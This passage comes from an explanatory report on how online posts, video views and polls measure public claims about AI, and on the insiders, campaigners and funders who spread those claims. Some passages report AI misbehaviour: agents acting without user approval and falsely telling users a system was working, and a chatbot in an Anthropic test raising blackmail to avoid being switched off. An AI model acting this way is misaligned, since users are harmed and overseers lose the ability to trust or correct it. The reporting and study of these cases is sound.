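Those studies tested how models apply labels. Rowe and colleagues also had a model create the categories, and another model might have created different ones. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same sample of 15 workplace interviews on each of six themes and asked for a codebook. The average number of detailed codes ranged from 15 to 25 across models.

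Tamme and colleagues then had each model label the full set of interviews three times. On a chance-corrected scale, each model's agreement with itself, using its own codebook, averaged between 0.76 and 0.92. When all eight models used one shared codebook, agreement between them was only about 0.69. A model can label consistently while leaving out a distinction that another would include. The researchers had no human codebook to compare against, so they can't say which model's categories were best.

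Other studies suggest that models tend to use broader categories than human analysts do. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model sorted material into ten themes where a human analyst had made 19. The workflow compared each new item with the existing themes, which may have limited the number of new ones. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) describes a model replacing a participant's word "ableism" with "discrimination". Similarly, a model might file a precise complaint about hospital scheduling software under "user frustration", and the totals would not show what the complaint was about.

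The breadth of categories also affects agreement. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) covers the notes that users add to misleading posts. When the researchers merged 60 categories into 42, for example by combining vaccine misinformation with other health misinformation, agreement among human labellers rose to a kappa of 0.431. Researchers can nearly always improve agreement by merging categories, but the merged categories record less detail about what people said.

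### What no label check can catch

Even perfect labels describe only the posts that researchers collected. Reddit's users are disproportionately young and American, so their posts are weak evidence of what retired people in Poland think. Post counts also don't measure how many people hold a view, because one user can write 20 posts.

The choice of keywords also affects which posts are collected. Koyama and colleagues searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farms", so they could have missed a neighbour who complained only about "that noisy warehouse". They then removed posts that had no comments and short posts with little engagement. This removed a lot of junk but also favoured posts that people wanted to argue about, and the study later compared how much argument each side attracted.

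Twitter has been harder to study since the company ended free access to its data in 2023. Brooks still gathered tweets for the 2025 study of AI camps, but Koyama and colleagues report that Reddit was the only platform where they could collect data in bulk. Much of the recent evidence therefore comes from Reddit. Anyone who compares tweets from 2022 with Reddit posts from 2026 may mistake a difference between platforms for a change in opinion.

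AI-written posts complicate the counts even when they are labelled correctly. If a bot posts that AI will end humanity, the post makes the threat claim and should count towards how widely that claim circulates, but not towards how many people are afraid. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that social media increasingly contains AI-written posts but do not estimate how many are in their collection.

Checking whether labelers agree can miss misread irony, because people miss jokes too. If two researchers and a model all take a sarcastic post about robot overlords literally, they can agree perfectly on the wrong label.

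### Why researchers use these methods anyway

Reading 5.7 million posts at a minute each would take one person about 47 years of full-time work. A model makes the job affordable and quick enough to repeat. Rowe and colleagues found that posts grieving for a discontinued AI companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced an older model with GPT-5, and the rise was visible within days. Labelling errors wouldn't explain such a spike unless they suddenly changed in the same week.

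Human labels aren't fully reliable either. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), two people sorted 300 reviews of AI apps into 12 categories, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.544. An older kind of program, which groups texts by similarity, agreed much less with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.241. It never matched the human label for reviews about trust or privacy, because people write about these subjects in many different words.

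Language models can come closer to matching human labellers. In *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts about managing time, agreement among three human labellers was 0.88 for the problems users described and 0.80 for their solutions, on a scale similar to kappa. The model's agreement with them was 0.81 and 0.72. Only four of the 14 themes appeared often enough in the test to be scored separately, so the rare themes remain mostly untested. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) cites one study in which newer models agreed better with human labellers and another in which accuracy fell as documents grew longer. Length should matter less for posts than for interviews.

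Another advantage is that Rowe and colleagues are releasing the prompts for every step of their method, whereas nobody can rerun the judgment of a folklorist who read 37 comment threads. They are releasing summaries instead of the original posts to protect users' privacy, so outsiders will find it harder to check the existing labels. Outsiders can still apply the prompts to new posts, and someone who thinks a calm prediction of extinction should count can edit that instruction and see how much the total changes.

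## Which claims are most common, and do surveys agree?

Which claims are most common depends on whether one counts posts, views or survey answers. Among videos that oppose AI, those about stolen art and deepfakes get more views than those about lost jobs, which in turn get more than those about human extinction. On Reddit, people who report harm from AI mostly complain about products that annoy them or don't work. When pollsters ask directly, however, about seven in ten Americans say they worry about jobs, and about as many say they worry about human survival.

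### What people watch on TikTok and YouTube

For *Memes > Doom*, researchers collected about 25,000 videos on AI from 2026, which together had more than two billion views. They searched TikTok and YouTube for keywords that suggested positive or negative feelings about AI, then transcribed the videos with software. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, discarded irrelevant videos and classified the rest as embracing or opposing AI. The models then rechecked those classifications under stricter rules and gave each video a topic from a fixed list. The researchers checked samples by hand and watched many of the videos themselves.

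Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one. The researchers call the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" because someone can make a video with AI without saying anything good about it. They weighted topics by views, so one video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

| Adopters' topics | Share of adopters' views | Resisters' topics | Share of resisters' views |
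|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job displacement | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Only two of the four public claims, those about jobs and threat, match a topic listed here. A video mocking AI companies' boasts might fall under general dislike, or among the 19% of resisters' views that fit none of the listed topics.

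The resisters' percentages also make these claims look more common than they are, because they exclude the adopters' videos. If the three-to-one margin held for views as well as for videos, existential risk would get about 2% of all views and job displacement about 3%. Videos about using AI to find a job or work faster would then have almost six times as many views as videos about AI taking jobs.

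The job videos differ from the usual expert warnings about office work. On TikTok they often concern manual and service jobs, and young people say their generation is "cooked". Many are personal, and speakers often blame someone by name, such as Mark Zuckerberg, whereas the Citrini memo about a crash in 2028 had no villain. The existential-risk topic is broad, including both clips of Geoffrey Hinton and a warning that AI can be "very demonic", so the 8% doesn't measure how often people hear the argument about superintelligence.

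A reader of the study objected that watching a video doesn't mean endorsing it. A video with two million views counts as adoption even if its comments are full of complaints about AI "slop", and some people watch things because they hate them. The reader suggested that the three-to-one margin may reflect what creators have an incentive to make. This is a good reason not to treat the margin as a measure of opinion, and *Memes > Doom* warns that it doesn't show that people feel positive about AI. The margin is still useful evidence of what people see when they scroll.

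Another reader questioned whether AI-made memes should count as positive, since making a dancing panda with AI expresses no view of AI. Without the memes, the margin would fall to about 1.7 to one, assuming they make up the same share of videos as of views. The choice of keywords also affects the result, because a search with more positive terms than negative ones would find more adopters, whatever the true balance on the two platforms.

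### What people report on Reddit

The Reddit catalogue of AI harms has a category for at least part of each claim. These are some of the counts Rowe and colleagues report, out of about 575,000 posts. A post can appear in several rows.

| Subcategory | Posts | Share of harm posts |
|---|---|---|
| Minor annoyances | 99,458 | 17.3% |
| Anxiety and existential distress | 40,959 | 7.1% |
| Ignored instructions | 32,427 | 5.6% |
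| Invented facts | 28,238 | 4.9% |
| Job displacement | 24,336 | 4.2% |
| Deepfakes | 14,929 | 2.6% |
| Vendor hype | 12,017 | 2.1% |
| Runaway agents | 8,933 | 1.6% |
| Copied artistic styles | 5,847 | 1.0% |

Taking these labels at face value would give the wrong ranking of claims, even if the model had labelled every post correctly. It would put the threat claim first, followed by jobs, hype and control.

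The total for the "anxiety and existential distress" label is an unreliable count of posts about extinction. It includes posts about career worries and omits calm arguments that AI will kill everyone, which the filter's rules excluded. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

The filter also removed calm predictions about jobs, but this probably lowered the jobs count less than the extinction count. Claims about extinction can only be predictions, while claims about jobs can also describe losses that have already happened, which the filter accepts as real harm.

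The counts for hype and control are low because the labels are narrow. Under the small codebook set out earlier, complaints that AI ignores instructions are a mild form of the control claim, and adding them would move control from last place to above jobs. Posts about invented facts, faulty code and wrong sums would count as hype, probably making it the most common of the four claims. Either the narrow or the broad version is defensible, so anyone who quotes a ranking should say which one it uses.

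The share of posts about vendor hype rose steadily between January 2025 and June 2026. The labels stayed the same, which makes this change easier to interpret. Many of these posts describe managers who order staff to use AI but don't know what it can do. One worker wrote that AI "is incapable of doing our jobs at the moment" but that the people in charge live in a dream world.

Posts about runaway agents increased steeply in early 2026, when tools that could operate a user's computer became widely available. In most of these posts, an agent did something important that the user had not approved and couldn't stop in time. Other users complained that an agent had repeatedly told them a system was working when the agent had never set it up. These users base their claims about control on experience, not on a theory of superintelligence.

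Complaints about copied artistic styles made up only 1% of the Reddit harm posts, although creative theft was the biggest topic among resisters on TikTok and YouTube. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of forums. The Reddit sample favoured forums devoted to AI, which an illustrator who refuses to use image generators has little reason to join. On TikTok, artists campaign under hashtags such as #noAI and coordinate requests to remove AI content.

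### What people discuss on Weibo

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* examines posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, dated January 2023 to September 2024. Work, productivity and industrial uses of AI formed the largest topic, appearing in 37.33% of the 152,485 posts about AI's social effects. The next most common topics were visions of the future (15.11%), creative work (14.37%), misinformation and deepfakes (13.35%), regulation (11.92%) and education (11.33%). Long-term and existential risk was a separate category but was not among these leading topics.

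The 37.33% covers all posts about work, including those about factories that adopt AI and employees who save time with it, so it doesn't measure how many people fear for their jobs. Most of these posts were neutral or informative, whereas 83.0% of the posts about misinformation and deepfakes were negative. Counting only negative posts would therefore put deepfakes much closer to work than counting all posts does.

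The researchers also excluded product announcements, tutorials, marketing, and entertainment with no clear social consequence. These rules would have excluded the dancing panda videos that boosted the adopters on TikTok. "Deepfake" was one of the 18 search terms, which must have raised that topic's ranking.

Over 20 months, the share of Weibo posts about work fell by about eight percentage points, while the share about education rose by nearly seven and the share about emotional interaction with AI rose by four. The balance of positive and negative posts within topics showed no clear change. A burst of posts about deepfakes at the end of August 2024 was large enough to distort that month's figures, so a study of that week alone would have produced a very different ranking of topics.

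### Data centres get more argument than praise

Results can depend heavily on whether researchers count posts or comments. In the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues, opposing posts about data centres outnumbered favourable ones by 2.6 to one but drew 8.5 times as many comments.

| Stance of the post | Posts | Comments | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against data centres | 246 | 43,946 | 179 |
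| In favour | 96 | 5,154 | 54 |
| No stance | 456 | 53,228 | 117 |

Part of the 8.5-fold difference arises because there were more opposing posts. The average opposing post drew a little over three times as many comments as the average favourable one. The researchers also labelled the posts, not the comments, so a comment defending a data centre under an opposing post counted towards the opposition's total. One widely upvoted comment under such a post argued that evaporative cooling, which consumes fresh water, is the most environmentally friendly way to remove heat.

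The five phrases with the most engagement in opposing posts came from three news stories: Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause in construction, a data centre in Wyoming that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and doubts from the head of IBM that spending on AI data centres would pay off. The last is a version of the bubble claim. The proportion of upvotes was similar for all three groups, so favourable posts were not especially unpopular with voters.

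Koyama and colleagues conclude that the gap between the sides widened over 86 weeks. But they measured the gap by subtracting the number of favourable posts from the number of opposing ones, and the total number of posts about data centres was rising quickly. If both sides had posted twice as much, the gap would have doubled even though the ratio between them hadn't changed.

Resource use was the main reason for opposition, at 42.8% of the opposing posts, followed by secrecy and disputed planning decisions at 34.2%. Neither is one of the four public claims, and energy and data centres together received only 6% of resisters' views on TikTok and YouTube. These complaints can still matter a great deal to people near a building site. Koyama and colleagues cite an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025.

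Surveys about data centres disagree. According to Koyama and colleagues, Pew found in 2026 that 39% of Americans thought data centres harmed the environment and 4% thought they helped it. But in a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment for data centres, 45% of respondents expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. The company has an interest in the result, but the questions also differ, since someone who thinks a data centre will harm the environment can still expect it to benefit the community through tax revenue.

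### What Americans tell pollsters about AI in general

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the latest, which Ipsos conducted from 9 to 13 October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

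The wording affected the positive answers most. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. When a Quinnipiac University poll in March asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The questions differ in more than one way, but many people who lean in favour of AI seem to choose a middle answer when one is offered.

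Public opinion of AI has also worsened. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and now outnumber them by more than five to one, although Pew changed the wording slightly. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of them has said so.

People use things they worry about, so these results are consistent with the popularity of adopters' videos. In its March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics that interested them. Since 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, at least 6% must belong to both groups, and the overlap is probably much larger.

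How pollsters find their respondents can matter more than how they word their questions. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

### Many expect fewer jobs, but fewer fear for their own

Americans are much more likely to believe that AI will take jobs in general than that it will take their own. TechSpot reports that 71% of people in Pew's June survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Only 5% expected more jobs.

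In a Quinnipiac poll covered by another TechSpot article, 70% of respondents, including 81% of Generation Z, worried about AI's effect on job opportunities. Only 30% of employed people worried that AI would make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21% a year before. Gallup found a similar level and trend when it asked about technology in general. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) puts the share of workers with this fear at 27%, up seven points in a year.

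People may be more optimistic about themselves than about everyone else, but the two answers can also both be true. If AI eliminated a quarter of all jobs, there would be fewer jobs, but three-quarters of workers would keep theirs. The general question also covers a 20-year period, and many of today's workers will have retired by the end of it.

The claim that AI will take jobs can look two or three times as common when survey questions are about jobs in the country rather than the respondent's own job. Online videos tend to focus on personal job loss, presumably because someone who has just lost a job has a story to tell.

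### Most say they worry about human survival

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Other polls that month found similar concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

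All three polls followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the concern may fade. The Quinnipiac question is also easy to agree with, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% can reasonably be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen.

When YouGov asked a stricter question about technology in general, a much lower share, 41%, were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The share was lower even though the question covered all technology, not just AI, probably because "will cause the end" is a stronger statement than "could potentially threaten". YouGov also uses a panel that people sign up for, while Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. In the same YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

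People can worry about human survival without accepting the claim that AI will escape human control. When Quinnipiac University asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News found that most people worry about rogue AI, but they may still consider it the lesser danger. Counting every statement about extinction under "AI escapes control" would misrepresent people who are more worried about human misuse.

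Worry that AI will end humanity is becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but is almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The parties are closer in general mood, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's June survey.

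### Sixteen worries in order

Polls that ask about one danger at a time can't show which danger people worry about most. The website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Travis M., in *Study Report*, gives the resulting order:

1. Misinformation, including deepfakes
2. Scams and manipulation
3. Authoritarian control
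4. Job losses
5. Concentration of power
6. Autonomous weapons
7. Handing more and more control to AI
8. Ideological bias
9. Plagiarism of human work
10. Bias and discrimination
11. Inequality
12. People secretly using AI
13. Superintelligence
14. Low-quality AI content
15. Relationships with AI
16. Suffering by AI systems

Superintelligence could rank thirteenth even though 73% worry about human survival, because people can be worried about superintelligence and still be more worried about a dozen other things. Every concern except the last had an average score above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned". The exact order in the middle of the list is uncertain because many of the scores were close together, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12.

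People who worried about one item tended to worry about the rest, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Someone's rating for superintelligence may therefore partly reflect a broad unease about AI. This helps explain why nearly any danger a pollster names gets a high score.

The Clearer Thinking list also limited what people could choose. It had no item for data centres or an investment bubble, which both became more prominent during the survey, or for the claim that AI doesn't work as advertised. It also left out corporate responsibility, which 32% of respondents discussed when YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended conversations about AI.

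The hype claim is hard to find in any of these surveys. Quinnipiac University has the nearest result, which is that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust is a poor measure of belief in the hype claim, since people may distrust an AI company because its products don't work or because they work too well.

### Why posts, views and polls give different rankings

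| Measure | Jobs | Threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts about AI harm | 4.2% | No separate count |
| Views of resisters' videos | 13% | 8% |
| Place among 16 concerns | 4th | 13th (superintelligence) |
| Share of Americans worried, when asked | 70% (job opportunities) | 73% (human survival) |

The percentages in the table have different bases. The first row is a share of posts by people who already have a complaint, and the last is a share of all adults, so the table doesn't show that worry about jobs is five times as common in polls as on TikTok.

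The three kinds of measure also record different behaviour: what people post, what they watch and how they answer pollsters. The same person can count towards a different narrative in each. An illustrator might post an angry video after discovering that an image generator has copied her style, watch a dozen clips of AI-made dancing pandas that evening, and tell a pollster the next day that she is somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. She would add one to the count of posts about creative theft, twelve to the views of AI memes, and one to the number of Americans who fear extinction.

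People usually post in response to an event. Every day, thousands of people get a wrong answer, receive an unexpected bill or lose a job, but nothing comparable prompts them to write about extinction. They tend to do that when a famous scientist gives an interview or a company announces an alarming model. Spontaneous posts will therefore mention extinction less often than one would expect from the number of people who worry about it.

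View counts depend on what platforms recommend and what people find entertaining. A few very popular videos can give a topic a high count even if hardly anyone else makes videos about it. Polls can reveal worries that people never mention online, because the pollster chooses the subject and answering takes almost no effort. They can also record a passing thought as an opinion.

Job loss fairly consistently ranks above extinction when a single study measures both, as in the video study and the Clearer Thinking survey. The two were level in the separate poll questions, but those questions differ too much to settle the order. Comparing answers to the same question over time, such as Pew's rise from 64% to 71% on jobs, is a better way to see which claim is gaining ground than comparing different questions.

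## Who starts and spreads these claims?

People may see a claim about AI because an AI company employee posted a warning, a campaign paid a YouTuber to make a video, or a newspaper covered either of these. An AI agent may also have written the post. Analysts who count claims need to know how they started and spread, because one well-placed person or donor can put a message in front of millions of people who would never have raised the subject themselves.

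### Insiders who go public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence.

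The announcement had more than 110 million views by the next day (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026) and 142 million after about 36 hours (Axios, *The AI twilight zone*). *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, put the total at 169 million on 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. About five-sixths of the 169 million views therefore came in the first day and a half. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

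Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had already said much the same as Coxon, and Dario Amodei had been giving Axios similar warnings for years. But this time colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", although he also published a plan to keep building. Washington was already nervous about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One case isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed to the message's spread.

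The claim then spread quickly from X to politicians and the press. Within two days Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the resignation as an incident or hazard. A researcher who counted every entry in the monitor as a harm would therefore include a warning about something that hasn't happened.

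Hubinger also said in his reply, quoted by NDTV, "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. People who repeat only the 10% figure can make it sound like an estimate of the danger from today's chatbots.

In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon says he left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. This is a good answer to the charge that such warnings are marketing, but only in his case. Axios also gives a reason to listen to the people who stayed, since they work with new models weeks before the public sees them. This early access helps them judge how fast AI is improving, but it helps less in judging whether a system that doesn't exist yet would kill everyone.

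### What executives say

Only the timing of Amodei's agreement with Coxon was unusual. Executives have made both the threat claim and the jobs claim for years, and several signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Elon Musk, who predicted the end of work, and Matt Shumer, who wrote a viral essay on job losses, also run AI companies.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) calls this "corporate alarmism" and quotes headlines that repeat it, including one about Anthropic warning of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing. It repeats the objection that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and also argues that such talk gives industry insiders more authority than the public and can support licensing rules too costly for small developers. Established companies could benefit from such rules, but other parts of the industry have spent heavily to prevent regulation, so the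 argument can't explain the whole industry's behaviour.

### Safety groups pay creators

*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how groups worried about extinction recruit people who already have an audience. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

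ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors videos on established channels. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science programme, got 1.8 million.

Sponsored creators don't always make the threat claim, or believe it. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, posts mainly about AI and work on TikTok, so money from people who worry about extinction can also help spread the jobs claim. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so analysts can't assume that a sponsored video reflects its maker's opinion.

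Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing people to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found a detail in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. YouTube's recommendations might have favoured it later anyway, but creators learn from experiences like this to use the most alarming wording they can defend. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how AI could take over the world, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

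The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, but he overstates its influence. If sponsored warnings about existential risk were the main cause of that dislike, the risk should have ranked much higher.

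Other critics object to the movement's ties to AI companies. Two of its biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, and the company's opponents say it would benefit from the regulation that campaigners want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who shares many of the movement's fears, thinks some of its members are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would hurt them. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, says that money on both sides has polarised the field. She thinks officials now treat AI safety as a cause to join or oppose, and that civil rights get too little attention.

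### The industry pays for messages too

Groups that oppose strict AI rules have announced much larger publicity budgets. Many work through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of the biggest, Leading the Future, and MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* covers another large campaign. Their main rival, Public First, wants tighter regulation, and some of Anthropic's money supports that side.

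| Group | Who is behind it | Message | Reported money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Rules that slow innovation help China | More than $100 million at launch |
| Build American AI | An offshoot of Leading the Future | One national set of rules; support for data centres | About $50 million in hand in August 2026 |
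| Innovation Council | Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide | Support for Trump's AI policies; opposition to state safety laws | $100 million campaign |
| Public First and its affiliates | Donors include Dario Amodei ($1 million) and Anthropic (millions, not for elections) | Tighter regulation | $15 million campaign aimed at conservatives |

In November 2025, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign of television, digital and social media advertisements, and planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, Newsio (2025) reported. As opposition to data centres grew, it paid for a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The message, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), was that the country could build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. This message addresses complaints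 about electricity and water more than it addresses any of the four public claims.

These budgets overstate how much the public hears about AI, because election advertisements often avoid the subject. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from an arm of Leading the Future that praised a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two rival super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Shortly before the general election, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

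Some promotion is harder to recognise as advertising. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles about AI, and most of the posts did not disclose any payment. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their links passed through the same tracking address, which he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and only three took a cautious view of AI.

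The links are good evidence that the influencers stood to earn money, but they seldom identify the client, though one post named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, so it has a side in the dispute. It has published its data, so others can check the pattern.

Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that US officials have also promoted AI with memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a serious danger. Such memes attack the people who claim AI is a threat, and can succeed without answering the claim.

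### Newspapers and television supply the plots

Journalists also decide what kind of story to tell about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared the lessons that news articles convey in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects from 12 English-language news organisations, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models then wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and picked out keywords.

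North American articles about AI were more likely to teach lessons about risk, greed and exploitation, and less likely to teach lessons about progress or cooperation. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common there than in the other regions. The obvious explanation is that North American journalists worry more about AI, but the comparison articles suggest another. These are the estimated shares of negative articles:

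| | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American news was more negative about everything, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman accounted for how negative each AI article was, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since warning about AI can itself make an article negative. The comparison with other subjects avoids that problem, so it is better evidence that North American reporting is negative in general.

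A cautionary moral needn't involve extinction, because the category also includes ethics, regulation and ordinary harm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* compared regions and found that existential threats received the most emphasis in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. The articles Piper and Pearman studied end two years before Coxon's resignation, so the balance may have changed.

American outlets don't all warn about the same things. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) analyses how Fox News has discussed AI risk since ChatGPT's release. The channel mostly describes the danger as coming from China or left-wing ideology, and treats dealing with it as each person's own responsibility. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. Hansen openly argues for a different way of discussing AI, and "red-techno scare" is an interpretation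 that a Fox viewer would probably reject. But the same themes appear elsewhere. The Texas advertisement promised to defeat China, and the influencers attacked "woke" AI. These similarities don't show who copied whom, but a count limited to hype, threat, control and jobs would miss much of what some conservative audiences hear about the dangers of AI.

### Firms that sell narrative monitoring

Companies that fear being blamed in these stories can pay for monitoring. Blackbird.AI tracks stories online and warns clients about those that could damage them, a service it calls "narrative intelligence". Its review *2025’s Biggest Narrative Attack Stories* recommends learning what conversation about an organisation normally looks like, then watching for anomalies that suggest a coordinated campaign. The firm also looks for bot-like accounts and offers clients a confidential report on their risks.

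One of Blackbird.AI's cases concerns Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actor whose creation angered people in Hollywood. The company says it found seven narratives, "each manipulated", about topics such as lost work and the ethics of training data. It reports that 36% of actors' posts emphasised "identity theft" and that 28% of conversations attacked talent agencies as "traitors".

The review doesn't report how many posts these percentages describe, how the firm chose them or how often its labels were wrong, and it doesn't define "manipulated". An actor who fears that a company will copy her face has a sincere complaint, even if bots repeat it. Anomalies are also ambiguous, because honest people may all post at once when something shocking happens.

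Even a fairly good bot detector could mislead without a published error rate. In another case, about the India-Pakistan conflict, Blackbird.AI reports that 18.5% of activity around one kind of content was bot-like. Suppose its software caught every bot but wrongly flagged one human post in ten. The true share of bot posts would be about 9%, and about half of the flagged posts would come from people.

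Blackbird.AI may have good answers to these questions and share them with clients. But it sells protection against the attacks it reports, so outsiders have reason to want evidence beyond its own statements. Rowe and colleagues' Reddit study had many errors, and readers can estimate their size only because the team published its checks.

### AI agents as authors

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and writing manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread widely on social media, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

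People were more involved in Moltbook than screenshots of the site suggested. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts operating the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per account. A security hole also let people post as any agent. Some of the most famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

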